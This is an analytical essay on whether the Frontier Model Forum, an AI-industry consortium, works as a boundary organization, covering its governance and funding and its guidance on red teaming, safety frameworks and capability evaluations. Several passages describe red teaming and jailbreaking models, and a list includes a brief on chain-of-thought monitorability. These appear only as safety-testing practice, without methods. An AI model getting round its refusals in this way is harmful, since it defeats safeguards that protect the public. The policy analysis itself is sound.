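# The Frontier Model Forum as a boundary organization between AI developers and governments

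## What is the Frontier Model Forum, and who governs it?

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit association of companies that build frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the current limit of capability. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its small staff works with specialists from the member firms to write guidance on testing such models for dangerous abilities and protecting them against misuse. The Forum's publications have no legal force, but it comments on drafts from the US standards agency, and its executive director has testified before Congress.

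The Forum therefore sits between the developers of these models and the governments that might regulate them. Social scientists call a body that works between experts and policymakers a boundary organization only if it answers to both. Whether the Forum answers to both depends partly on who appoints its board, who funds it, and whether anyone outside the member companies has a say.

### Founding and mandates

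The four founders announced the Forum on 26 July 2023. Their joint text, published by Google as the blog post *Frontier Model Forum*, listed four objectives: safety research, best practices, sharing knowledge with policymakers, academics and civil society, and supporting applications of AI to problems such as climate change and early cancer detection. The founders also offered to contribute their work to existing government efforts, such as the G7's Hiroshima process on AI, and planned to consult governments and civil society on the Forum's design.

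By September 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's governance page had three mandates:

- to identify best practices and support the development of standards for frontier AI safety and security
- to advance the science of the subject
- to facilitate information sharing among government, academia, civil society and industry

The Forum has dropped its objective about climate and cancer and narrowed the range of risks it addresses. In 2023 the founders wrote of "a wide range of potential risks". The Forum now focuses on significant risks to public safety and security, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats and advanced cyberattacks.

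Much of the work on best practices concerns frontier AI frameworks, which are developers' published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Older documents call these safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum claims in its *Annual Report* for 2024–2025 that it played a key role in pioneering them.

Such a framework depends on its capability thresholds, which are the stated levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must assess a model further or add safeguards. An example is a certain level of practical help with making a biological weapon. If a threshold is too high, the safeguards come too late, so it matters a good deal who sets it.

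The government body that comes up most often is CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models. It is part of NIST, the standards agency within the Commerce Department, and was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. The Forum joined the institute's consortium of outside organizations as a founding member, as it announced in *FMF Joins USAISI Consortium as a Founding Member* (2024). By October 2026 CAISI had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

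### Who belongs

At launch, membership was open to organizations that develop *and* deploy frontier models. The requirements had loosened by 20 May 2024, when Amazon and Meta joined. According to the Frontier Model Forum's announcement, the two firms had to show that they were building toward frontier models or deploying them, and that they had a record of including safety measures in development.

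A member of the Frontier Model Forum must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and must publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, according to a June 2025 copy of the Forum's *Membership* page. It must also have a review process that can delay or suspend a model's deployment, and support safety research, including third-party evaluations. It commits to take part in the Forum's activities and help fund them for at least three years. A company with no safety policy would fail these criteria, but applicants supply the evidence that they meet them, and the criteria make no provision for an outsider to check it.

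The Frontier Model Forum's own website makes it unclear how many members it has now. The text of its homepage, in a copy from August 2026, names only the four founders. The short list still appears in the press. Kumari's *Explained*, a November 2026 article in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, says the members "include" OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, published by Tom's Hardware the same month, also names only those four, but correctly calls them founders.

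The Forum has six members. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, listed them to a House subcommittee on 4 June 2026 as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The annual report lists six directors, one from each firm, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page, which also lists its news by date, showed no departure or new admission as of September 2026. The executive director's testimony to Congress is a better authority than the Forum's homepage, which is probably out of date where it differs. The homepage still features a technical report from April 2025, and some of its wording dates from the 2023 launch.

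All six members are American companies. No Chinese or European developer belongs, and neither does xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

### What counts as a frontier model

The founders first defined a frontier model as a large-scale model that exceeded the capabilities "currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read literally, this definition excludes every released model, because a released model is already an existing one.

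By September 2024 the Forum had a workable replacement definition, which it still uses for membership. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. Performance can be measured by a range of conventional benchmarks or by assessments of high-risk capabilities.

An example with invented models illustrates the definition. Suppose that no other models exist, that the models are compared only by their scores on a single 100-point test, and that each becomes widely deployed on the first day of the month given.

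| Model | Wide deployment | Score | Frontier model on 1 June 2026? | Frontier model on 1 November 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | March 2025 | 60 | Yes | No |
| B | October 2025 | 72 | Yes | Yes |
| C | February 2026 | 80 | Yes | Yes |
| D | April 2026 | 66 | Yes | No |
| E | May 2026 | 58 | No | No |

On 1 June 2026, only model A has been out for a year, so the score to beat is 60. B, C and D all beat it, even though D is 14 points behind the leader. E, the newest of the five, does not. A qualifies because the wording compares it only with *other* year-old models, and there are none.

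Five months later, B has also been out for more than 12 months, and the score to beat rises to 72. D drops out, although it hasn't changed. B stays in because A is the only other model that old, and C stays in with its score of 80.

The definition therefore covers the leading model and others up to roughly a year behind it. The Forum says it wants to include more firms than those with the best current model. If a company stops improving its models, they will eventually fall outside the definition, but the company won't necessarily lose its membership, because the criteria require the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale.

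The Forum has not specified which benchmarks count or how many users a model needs to count as widely deployed. Because the definition uses the word "or", a model with mediocre general scores could presumably still qualify by outperforming the year-old models on tests of, say, hacking skill.

### Board, staff and money

The Forum is a Delaware corporation with an address in Palo Alto, California. It is exempt from income tax under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers business leagues, chambers of commerce and similar associations. These associations exist to promote the shared interests of a trade and may not pay out profits to private owners. Charities, which fall under the better-known section 501(c)(3), must serve a public purpose and can do only limited lobbying. Business associations may lobby much more freely, though the Forum has a policy against lobbying.

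The member firms control the Forum. According to its first tax return, which covers July 2023 to June 2024 and is available on Siviq, a website that republishes the filings of American non-profits, the Forum has one class of voting members, and each member appoints one director. The Forum also reported that no one outside the board has to approve the board's decisions. It counted four of its five voting directors as independent, which for tax purposes roughly means that they take no pay from the non-profit and have no significant business dealings with it. A full-time employee of a member company can meet that test.

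The annual report for 2024–2025 gives this board:

| Member firm | Director | Position at the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nicole Foster | Director, Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
| Anthropic | Michael Sellitto | Head of Global Affairs |
| Google | Owen Larter | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs, Google DeepMind |
| Meta | Polina Zvyagina | Director, AI Policy and Governance |
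| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer |
| OpenAI | Sasha Baker | Head of National Security Policy |

Four of the six directors have policy, public affairs or global affairs in their titles, and judging by their titles, none heads a technical safety team. Final authority over the Forum therefore rests mostly with people who work on their company's public policy positions. This does not make the Forum's documents unscientific, because the directors don't write them alone and, according to the first tax return, each director spends about an hour a week on the Forum.

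Meserole leads the Forum day to day. The Forum announced his appointment on 25 October 2023. He came from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, where he had directed an initiative on AI and emerging technology (Reuters, 2023). The Forum hired its next employee in March 2024.

The members also fund the Forum. In the year to June 2024 it took in $2,001,096, of which $2,000,000 was membership dues and none was donations or grants. It spent about half of the total. According to its annual report, operating revenue rose from $2 million in fiscal 2024 to $3 million in fiscal 2025, while the share of spending on programs rose from 55% to 61% and the share on administration fell from 42% to 35%. Philanthropists have contributed to the AI Safety Fund, a research fund that the Forum now manages, but that money is for grants.

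The Forum has not published what each firm pays. The figures would fit a flat fee of $500,000 per firm, which would total $2 million from four founders and $3 million from six members. The Forum was also still owed exactly $500,000 at the end of June 2024. This is a guess based on round numbers, and it assumes that the annual report's fiscal 2024 is the year covered by the tax return.

Either way, the budget is tiny by the standards of the firms that provide it. It is also smaller than that of CAISI, the government's testing center, though by less than one might expect. CAISI gets $10 million a year, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), and had no permanent leader in November 2026.

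### The missing Advisory Board

The founders had promised one body that would include other people, an Advisory Board to help guide the Forum's strategy and priorities. In the launch announcement, they said the Forum would establish it "over the coming months" with members from a diversity of backgrounds. When the Forum named Meserole in October 2023, it again promised the board in the coming months. The same promise was still on its website in a copy from May 2024, ten months after the launch.

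By September 2024, the Frontier Model Forum no longer gave a deadline. Its About page that month said that a global advisory board, including leaders from academia and civil society, "will also" inform the Forum's work. Two years later, that sentence was gone from the governance text, which now mentions only the executive director and the operating board.

The Forum very likely never set up the advisory board. Its news list goes back to its first day and includes grant rounds, new members and the hiring of the director, but no announcement of a board. The Forum would probably have announced one, since a board of well-known academics would have been good publicity. It may have set up an informal group without a public name. The Forum has published no explanation for dropping the plan.

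Outsiders take part in the Forum's work. For example, its group on biological risks has held regular meetings with biosafety experts from outside the member firms. But these experts attend as guests, and the governance text doesn't entitle them to a reply if the Forum ignores their advice. Governments also have no seat on the board and cannot appoint anyone to it.

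## What makes a body a boundary organization?

David Guston, then at Rutgers University, developed the idea of a boundary organization in articles published in 1999 and 2001. He wanted to explain how some institutions keep the trust of both scientists and politicians. He built on two older ideas, boundary-work and boundary objects, which are also useful on their own for judging an industry consortium. All of these writings predate the Forum and were written with museums, farms and air pollution in mind, so applying them to a group of AI companies takes some interpretation.

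### Boundary-work

Philosophers have long looked for the feature that separates science from other activities. Karl Popper, for example, proposed that a theory is scientific only if evidence could refute it. The sociologist Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, instead studied how scientists themselves draw the line when they address the public or politicians. In what he called boundary-work, scientists attribute selected characteristics to science so that some other activity falls outside it. Research money, university posts and public trust can depend on where the line falls.

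Gieryn's main example is John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in Victorian London and wanted more public support for science. Two obstacles were the Church's power over education and a common belief in Britain that engineers had built the steam engine and the telegraph without help from scientists. Tyndall described science as empirical and practically useful when he argued against the Church, but as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake, like reading the Iliad, when he argued against the engineers. Science really is both, so Gieryn doesn't accuse Tyndall of dishonesty for choosing the description that helped him in each dispute.

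Tyndall was trying to expand the authority of science. Gieryn found that scientists also use boundary-work to exclude rivals, as the anatomists of Edinburgh did with phrenologists, who claimed to read a person's character from the bumps on the skull. The use most relevant to AI companies is protecting a profession's autonomy. In the early 1980s, officials in the Reagan administration wanted to restrict the circulation of research that might help the Soviet military. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences responded in 1982 with a report that separated basic research at universities from its technological applications. The panel argued that the leaks came mostly from sources such as equipment sales and espionage, so the government should leave university research alone. But when it discussed funding, the panel stressed how much American technology owed to basic research.

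The panel had members from science, industry and government, but its recommendations suited the scientists very well. Mixed membership is therefore weak evidence that a body is balanced.

A company that described a danger threshold as purely technical would also be doing boundary-work. Setting the threshold involves a technical judgment about how capable a model is at helping someone make a weapon and a political judgment about how much of that risk the public should bear. The company might still be right that its engineers know things that officials don't.

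### Boundary objects

People can work together without agreeing on what the work is for. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, showed how this happened at the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley, between 1907 and 1939. Annie Alexander, a rich amateur naturalist, founded and paid for the museum because she wanted a record of California's wildlife before it disappeared. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted data for a theory of how changing environments drive evolution. Amateur collectors cared about conservation and enjoyed the camping trips. The university wanted prestige, and trappers mostly wanted money.

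Grinnell gave the collectors a standard form to fill in for each animal and required them to record its habitat and time of capture. He didn't try to convert them to his theory. They could fill in the form without knowing any evolutionary biology, and he could use the results for his own research.

Star and Griesemer call such a form a boundary object. Each group can adapt a boundary object to its own needs, but it stays stable enough for all of them to recognize it as the same thing. Its meaning is loose when the groups use it together and becomes more exact when one group works with it alone. They found four types at the museum:

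- **Repositories** are ordered collections, like the museum's specimens, from which each group can take what it needs.
- **Ideal types** are descriptions vague enough to fit many cases. The concept of a species is an example.
- **Coincident boundaries** are shared outlines with different contents. Collectors' maps of California had campsites and trails on them, while the biologists filled the same outline with ecological "life zones".
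- **Standardized forms** let people in different places record information in the same way.

The term "frontier model" and capability thresholds could both work as ideal types. A developer might use a threshold to decide when to add safeguards, and an agency might use the same threshold to decide which models to test first.

Using the same words doesn't prove that two groups share a boundary object. Star and Griesemer mention imposition, coercion and silencing as other ways of dealing with conflicting views. If an agency copied a definition from the companies because it had no staff to write its own, its text would look just like the result of successful cooperation. Better evidence of a boundary object would be an agency changing the definition to suit its own task while the companies could still use it.

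### Guston's three criteria

Guston worried that boundary objects last only as long as people on both sides choose to use them. One of his examples is the patent, which a scientist can use to establish who made a discovery first and a politician can use to measure whether publicly funded research is productive. If politicians stop accepting patents as a measure, the arrangement ends. He thought "standardized packages", such as model agreements for joint research between government scientists and private firms, were sturdier because they change what people do on both sides, but these also depend on consent.

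Guston (2001), in *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, therefore added organizations to the list of things that can stabilize the boundary. He had set out his criteria at a workshop in December 1999. According to Guston, Clark and colleagues (2000), in *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, a boundary organization does the following:

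- It gives people the opportunity, and sometimes the incentive, to create and use boundary objects and standardized packages.
- It involves people from both sides of the boundary, along with professionals who often mediate between them.
- It works at the frontier between politics and science and has distinct lines of accountability to each.

The accountability criterion comes from principal-agent theory, which is about one party (the principal) delegating a task to another (the agent). The agent usually knows more than the principal. It may hide its weaknesses before it gets the job (adverse selection) or cut corners afterwards (moral hazard). Principals try to solve these problems with incentives and monitoring.

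A boundary organization has principals in both politics and science. Politicians delegate to it because they want research that serves public goals, and scientists cooperate because they want support and some protection for their own aims. If it neglects either side, that side can stop cooperating. Guston expected this dependence on both to keep the organization balanced, even while people inside it kept arguing about where science ends and politics begins.

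An organization can be held accountable through means other than funding. The workshop report includes David Cash's study of agricultural extension, the American system that brings university research to farmers. An elected committee in each county helps the local extension educator set priorities. The educator works for the state's agricultural college, but the committee can recommend whom the college hires or fires. The educator therefore has good reason to listen to both farmers and scientists.

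Guston distinguished the work of boundary organizations from "boundary-spanning", an older term in the sociology of organizations. An organization engages in boundary-spanning when it builds relationships with outsiders, or even brings a few into its decision-making, to gain resources and insulate itself from outside authority. It may meet with officials as often as a boundary organization does, but the officials can't make it change what it does.

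The concept is somewhat flexible. One of Guston's examples is the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress until Congress abolished it in 1995, mainly to save money. Guston credited its reputation for neutrality to a governing board with both Democrats and Republicans. The two sides in this example were political parties, which does not closely match his own definition. *Toward a general theory of boundary work* (Clark, Tomich and colleagues, 2010) later emphasized participation, governance and boundary objects, and "governance" is broader than accountability to two sides. This flexibility is a risk when the body being examined would benefit from the label.

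Guston and his colleagues only hypothesized that boundary organizations help useful knowledge pass between science and policy. Workshop participants examined five likely candidates to see whether the idea was plausible, and concluded that it was useful. Five cases chosen this way can't show that boundary organizations do better than other bodies.

### The Health Effects Institute

The standard example of a boundary organization is the Health Effects Institute, which studies how air pollution affects health. In an account for the workshop, Terry Keating of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) described the institute as it was around 2000.

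In the late 1970s the EPA and the car industry were fighting over emissions standards and the science behind them. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977 required the EPA to ban any new vehicle or part that threatened public health, and required manufacturers to prove that their products did not. The companies needed research that the EPA would believe, but the EPA had little reason to trust theirs.

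Charles Powers, a vice president at the engine maker Cummins, and Michael Walsh, an EPA official responsible for vehicle pollution, proposed an independent institute. The EPA and the industry each paid about $3 million, half of its budget. Both sponsors approved appointments to the board, which then acted independently. The board's first chair was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor, and its members included the presidents of Stanford University and Bell Labs.

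A research project went through these steps:

1. The institute's staff and a research committee of outside experts asked both sponsors what they needed to know.
2. They designed a set of projects and invited researchers to apply.
3. The committee, the staff and external reviewers assessed the proposals, and the board approved the choice of researchers.
4. The institute signed a contract with the researchers and audited their work while it was under way.
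5. A separate review committee examined the draft report and obtained further outside reviews. The institute published this criticism together with the researchers' findings.

The sponsors could therefore influence which questions were studied but had much less control over the findings. A researcher who slanted a study toward the car industry would have had to get it past the audits and then a published critique by people who hadn't commissioned it.

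Keating worked for one of the sponsors, and Powers is a co-author of the workshop report, so this is a friendly account. The best outside evidence in it is a 1993 National Academy of Sciences review. The reviewers found that the institute's research was high-quality but lacked relevance and timeliness. They recommended a better relationship with the sponsors, a wider range of funders and less insistence on balanced funding. The institute later broadened its board, mission and sponsorship.

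An exact split of the money is therefore probably not essential. The protection came from several features together, especially the board that both sponsors had approved and the separate review committee. The 1977 law mattered too, because it gave the companies a strong reason to pay for research they couldn't control. Companies that don't have to prove their products safe have less reason to accept such an arrangement.

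### Bodies between firms and open-source projects

Researchers have also applied the idea beyond science and government. O'Mahony and Bechky (2008), in *Boundary Organizations*, used interviews and observation to study four open-source software projects, whose volunteers publish their code for anyone to use. These projects challenged the business model of firms that sold proprietary software, but the volunteers and the firms shared some interests. They collaborated through new organizations that stood between them.

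O'Mahony and Bechky found that the boundary organizations they studied helped the two sides manage governance (who makes decisions), membership, ownership of the results and control over production (who directs the work). The volunteer communities designed these organizations themselves, so a body can apparently become a boundary organization even if one side sets it up. Being founded by four AI companies therefore doesn't rule the Forum out.

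The open-source cases were interesting because the volunteers and the firms disagreed about how people should make and own software. Calling the Forum a boundary organization between competing AI companies would miss the importance of that kind of disagreement. Google and OpenAI compete for customers, but any rules on frontier models would bind both of them, and they are likely to be on the same side on many questions of regulation.

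### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

Guston's criteria describe how an organization is built, and a well-built organization can still produce reports that nobody uses. Cash and colleagues (2003), in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, proposed a test of the information itself. They argued that efforts to put science to use are more likely to succeed if they increase three qualities at once:

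- **Salience:** the information is relevant to the people who have to make a decision.
- **Credibility:** the information is scientifically convincing.
- **Legitimacy:** people accept the process behind the information as fair.

Cash and colleagues drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, a study of how scientists communicate about eruptions. That is more than the five cases at Guston's workshop, although Cash and colleagues mostly wanted to explain matters of environment and development.

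The Health Effects Institute shows why this test is worth adding. In 1993 it had two sponsors with equal shares and an independent board, and the Academy's reviewers thought well of its science. It still did poorly on salience, because its findings often weren't what the sponsors needed or came too late.

An industry consortium is likely to be stronger on salience and credibility than on legitimacy. Engineers at AI companies know which tests are practical and can describe current models, which helps with salience. Their access to unreleased models and internal data can also make their technical claims more credible, provided that outsiders can check some of them. Legitimacy is harder to establish, because a better description of the laboratory methods won't reassure someone who suspects that the companies will set a threshold high for their own convenience.

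### Questions for an industry consortium

The following table turns the criteria into questions about a body like the Forum.

| Criterion | Question | Evidence that would support a "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary objects | Do officials use the consortium's terms for their own purposes? | An agency adapts a definition or threshold to a task that the companies didn't choose |
| Participation | Do people from both sides, and mediators, help make the documents? | Officials or independent experts get a draft changed before publication |
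| Accountability | Can each side make the consortium change course? | A government can appoint directors, withhold money it needs or end its mandate |
| Salience | Do the documents help with decisions that officials face? | An agency relies on one while a decision is still open |
| Credibility | Do independent experts find the technical claims convincing? | Outsiders repeat a test or inspect the data behind a recommendation |
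| Legitimacy | Do people outside the companies accept the process as fair? | Critics can comment on drafts, and the consortium publishes its replies |

Some common kinds of evidence are weaker than they look. A citation in a government document shows that an official knew of a text, but the official may have cited a dozen others. A meeting with an agency shows contact, but not who influenced whom. Similar wording in two documents could mean that the agency borrowed from the companies, the companies borrowed from the agency, or both used an earlier source. Dates and successive drafts can sometimes show which happened.

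### Who the Forum answers to

Most of these questions require evidence about particular documents, but the accountability question can be answered in part from the Forum's rules. The member companies appoint all of its directors and pay for its operations, so they are clearly its principals. Governments have no comparable power. The Forum says on its governance page that it provides public benefits related to AI safety and security, but the page describes no way for a public body to judge whether it has done so, or to act if it hasn't.

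The Forum's staff also have an incentive to keep officials satisfied, because the member companies presumably want guidance that officials will take seriously. If agencies stopped reading the Forum's documents or inviting its staff to meetings, membership would be worth less to the companies, and some might stop paying.

But this incentive works only through the companies. The US government has less control over the Forum than a county committee of farmers has over its extension educator. If officials considered a threshold much too high and all six members were happy with it, the officials could ignore the document, criticize it or write a rule of their own. They couldn't remove a director, cut the Forum's budget or insist on a new draft, and no rule on the governance page entitles them to see the evidence behind the threshold.

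The advisory board the founders promised would not have changed this by itself. It would have helped with participation, but advisers who can't appoint or dismiss anyone aren't principals.

To resemble the Health Effects Institute, the Forum would need both a second principal and a group of independent scientists, so a government seat on its board would not be enough. The regulator and the industry both sponsored the institute's work, and independent scientists carried it out and reviewed it. The Forum's member companies supply its money and much of its expertise, and they are also the companies that any rules would cover. No separate group of scientists has authority over the Forum's findings.

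Judged by its formal rules, the Forum does not meet Guston's accountability criterion. It is closer to what he called boundary-spanning, but that label also implies that the companies use it to hold off outside authority, which the rules alone can't establish. Guston didn't say that accountability has to be written into an organization's bylaws, so a regular practice might count. For instance, an agency might ask the Forum for guidance on a specific danger, reject the draft as too weak and receive a stricter one that the members had not wanted. A few episodes like that would be good evidence that the Forum answers to someone besides the companies that fund it.

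## How does the Forum write its documents, and which terms have they defined?

The Forum has described who contributes to its documents and what material they use, but its descriptions do not set out a procedure with deadlines, voting rules or a right of reply. The best clues to how the documents are written are the remarks about method they contain.

### From company practice to publication

The Forum divides its work into workstreams by subject. In its annual report, it listed AI-Bio, AI-Cyber, AI Security (protecting the models themselves from attackers) and Frontier AI Frameworks. By March 2026, it had added AI-Nuclear to its website's menu.

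The Forum's documents on safety frameworks show how company practice becomes Forum guidance. Anthropic announced its policy in September 2023, the same month that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, published on the idea. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also wrote policies. According to the introduction to the Forum's technical reports, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such frameworks. The Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, published in November 2024, combined the members' policies, the Seoul commitments and advice from experts. Longer reports on how to carry out each part followed in 2025.

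For its guidance on evaluations, the Forum interviewed safety experts at its member firms and held workshops with them. In *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* (July 2024), the Forum said it would include feedback from outside researchers "where possible". The AI-Bio workstream was more open, and its meetings with outside biosafety experts informed three briefs. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) again drew on discussions among experts at member firms.

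The companies almost certainly wrote much of the Frontier Model Forum's first document, *What is Red Teaming?* (2023), themselves. It appeared the day before the Forum announced its executive director, and Anthropic's part is in the first person ("We taught the experts how to jailbreak our models"). The later reports have a uniform style, so readers can't tell who drafted which part.

Finally, the Forum publishes material "following careful review", according to its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* page. The page doesn't identify the reviewers or specify whether all six members have to agree.

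### Authors, reviewers and dissent

The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 technical reports name no individual authors, and the items on its *Updates* page carry only the organization's name. When it introduced its taxonomy of biological evaluations, the Forum credited "a diverse group of external experts" without naming them. Some of these experts may prefer anonymity because they work on weapons risks, but it means nobody can ask them whether the Forum took their advice.

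The Forum is more open about its written sources. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) draws on publications by the UK and US government AI institutes, the research organization RAND, METR and a California policy group, as well as the members' own frameworks. Outsiders' ideas clearly get into the documents, but the Forum's members and staff choose which ones.

Disagreement among the member companies is hard to see in the Forum's documents. The Forum presented its framework components as "a preliminary consensus among member firms". Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) acknowledged that members often differ in their aims and approaches but didn't say which firm does what. If five firms favored a practice and one refused, the published text might leave the practice out or attribute it to "some developers", and readers couldn't tell how close the members had come to a firmer recommendation.

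The Frontier Model Forum invites comments by email on several of its technical reports after publishing them. The "Public Comments" section of its publications page lists the Forum's own submissions to the US government, including one on a NIST outline for a testing standard. The page has no section for comments that the Forum received or for its replies. The Health Effects Institute, by contrast, published its reviewers' criticism alongside each study. Officials may see Forum drafts privately, but outsiders can't show that an official changed one because the drafts aren't published.

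### What the Forum has published

Issue briefs are short statements of early views, usually on one question. Technical reports describe members' practice at greater length, and three of the 2025 reports are between 17 and 27 pages long. The Forum has used a third label, "research update", only once, for a document on nuclear security. The Forum's publications page did not list that category in October 2025.

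By September 2026 the list contained 18 issue briefs, five technical reports and the one research update:

| Year | Issue briefs | Technical reports and research updates |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | What is Red Teaming? (24 Oct) | None |
| 2024 | Measuring Training Compute (2 May); Foundational Security Practices (31 July); Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations (31 July); Components of Safety Frameworks (8 Nov); AI for Cyber Defense (22 Nov); Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations (20 Dec); Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Safety Evaluations (20 Dec) | None |
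| 2025 | Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks (7 Feb); Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations (18 Mar); Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds (12 May); Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations (30 July) | Frontier Capability Assessments (22 Apr); Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks (18 June); Frontier Mitigations (30 June); Third-Party Assessments (4 Aug) |
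| 2026 | Chain of Thought Monitorability (27 Jan); Adversarial Distillation (23 Feb); Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks (12 May); Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents (3 June); Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks (7 July); Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools (31 July) | Research update: Frontier AI and Nuclear Security (30 Jan). Technical report: Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks (13 Feb) |

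### Red teaming

In cybersecurity, a red team imitates a realistic attacker to find weaknesses in a system. The Frontier Model Forum noted in 2023 that people used the term loosely for AI, and defined red teaming as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" to identify harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure. The definition covers the whole system, including its data and applications, as well as the model's answers.

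Most of the brief consists of four examples from the founders:

| Company | What it tested | Who or what did the probing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | GPT-4 without Microsoft's safeguards, then Bing Chat with them | More than 20 of its own specialists, later more than 50 | New risks to investigate, and examples for larger measurements |
| OpenAI | Early versions of GPT-4 | 41 outside researchers and professionals | A list of initial risks, some of which remained after fixes |
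| Google DeepMind | A chatbot version of its Gopher model | Another language model | About 500,000 questions that drew offensive replies |
| Anthropic | Its models' usefulness for a biological attack | Biosecurity experts, for more than 150 hours | Signs that models could sometimes give expert-level knowledge |

A company that only ran an automated search for offensive replies could truthfully claim to red team its models without testing whether they help with weapons. The brief sets no minimum for the testers' expertise, time or access, and no rule about which findings should delay a release. In its own contribution, Anthropic called red teaming "more art than science".

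Days after the brief appeared, the White House issued an executive order on AI that also relied on the term "red teaming." *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) calls the order's description "strikingly vague" and cites the Forum's remark about the lack of clarity. Although red teaming was the first term the Forum had defined, it later quoted the order's definition in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. The taxonomy says red teaming "may refer to" a structured effort to find flaws in a model or system, often in a controlled environment and together with its developers.

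A developer and a regulator can agree on either definition of red teaming and still want different things from it. Microsoft's team tested Bing Chat in weekly rounds and passed its findings to the engineers who built the safeguards. For such a team, finding 20 flaws in a week is a good result, but a regulator could read the same flaws as evidence that the product isn't ready. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, also describes red teaming as a way to find and fix weaknesses, but its *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* notes that the UK's AI Safety Institute uses it to scrutinize how well the industry's safeguards hold up.

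### The parts of a safety framework

The brief on framework components has more to say about what companies *should* do. It has five parts:

- **Risk identification:** the company works out how its models could cause severe harm, particularly through CBRN weapons or cyberattacks.
- **Thresholds:** it defines the capabilities or levels of risk that would require stronger safeguards, and explains why it chose them.
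- **Assessment:** it describes how and when it will check whether a model has reached a threshold.
- **Mitigation:** it describes the safeguards for each threshold, and commits to appropriate action, such as restricting development and release, if it has no effective safeguards.
- **Governance:** it explains who makes sure that the company follows the framework, and how the framework can change.

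The brief's footnotes match each part to one or more of the Seoul commitments. The brief therefore turned promises companies had already made to governments into an outline for a document.

The commitment to restrict development is the most demanding item. Much of the rest leaves companies discretion. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs six times before the summary table, including in the passages on outside oversight and on publishing assessment results. Two companies could follow the outline and still have very different policies, one with published results and an outside monitor and the other with neither. The outline also sets no values for the thresholds.

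### Evaluations and capability assessments

The December 2024 taxonomy sorts the tests that companies run before a release by method and by purpose. The three methods are benchmarks (standard tests with scores), red teaming, and controlled trials with human participants.

A *maximal capability evaluation* measures the most a model can do before the developer adds safeguards. A *safeguard evaluation* measures what users can still get out of it afterwards. A company needs both because a model that refuses dangerous requests may still have the knowledge to answer them, and someone who gets around the refusals can use it.

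An *uplift study* measures how much a model adds to what people could do without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of 100 novices complete a laboratory task with a model's help, and 18 of another 100 complete it with only a search engine. The uplift is 12 percentage points. If the second group could also use an older chatbot and 25 of them succeeded, the uplift would fall to 5 points, even though the first group's result hadn't changed. The taxonomy doesn't specify what the model should be compared with. In its earlier advice on evaluations, the Frontier Model Forum sensibly recommended that a range of scientists openly discuss the right baseline where experts disagree about a risk.

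By April 2025 the Forum had moved from single tests to frontier capability assessments. It defines these as procedures for determining whether a frontier model has capabilities that could increase risks to public safety and security. An evaluation is one structured test, while an assessment includes several tests and the analysis of what they mean. The Frontier Model Forum describes three kinds, which a developer can use in sequence:

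1. In a relative capability assessment, the developer compares the new model with an older one that it has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, for example, the developer may conclude that it poses no greater biological risk.
2. In a bottleneck assessment, experts identify a skill that stops most people from causing harm, such as practical laboratory work. The developer tests whether the model can supply that skill.
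3. In a threat simulation, people attempt a large part of a harmful task in a safe imitation, with and without the model. The difference in their success is a direct measure of uplift.

The first kind takes days, and the second usually takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. The first kind relies on the developer's earlier judgment of an older model, so if that judgment was wrong, clearing weaker models by comparison repeats the mistake. It is also of limited use for a company's best new model, which will usually outscore the earlier ones.

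The definition covers CBRN weapons, advanced cyberattacks and some kinds of autonomous behavior, such as a model doing AI research by itself. The report does not cover tests of new safeguards or checks by third parties. It also gives no detailed guidance on when a capability becomes worrying enough to require action. The Forum acknowledged this gap and wrote that filling it would involve "normative considerations about acceptable risk levels" as well as evidence. This counts in the Forum's favor, because a group trying to pass off a political choice as engineering, the kind of boundary-work that Gieryn described, would be unlikely to point out that the choice involves value judgments.

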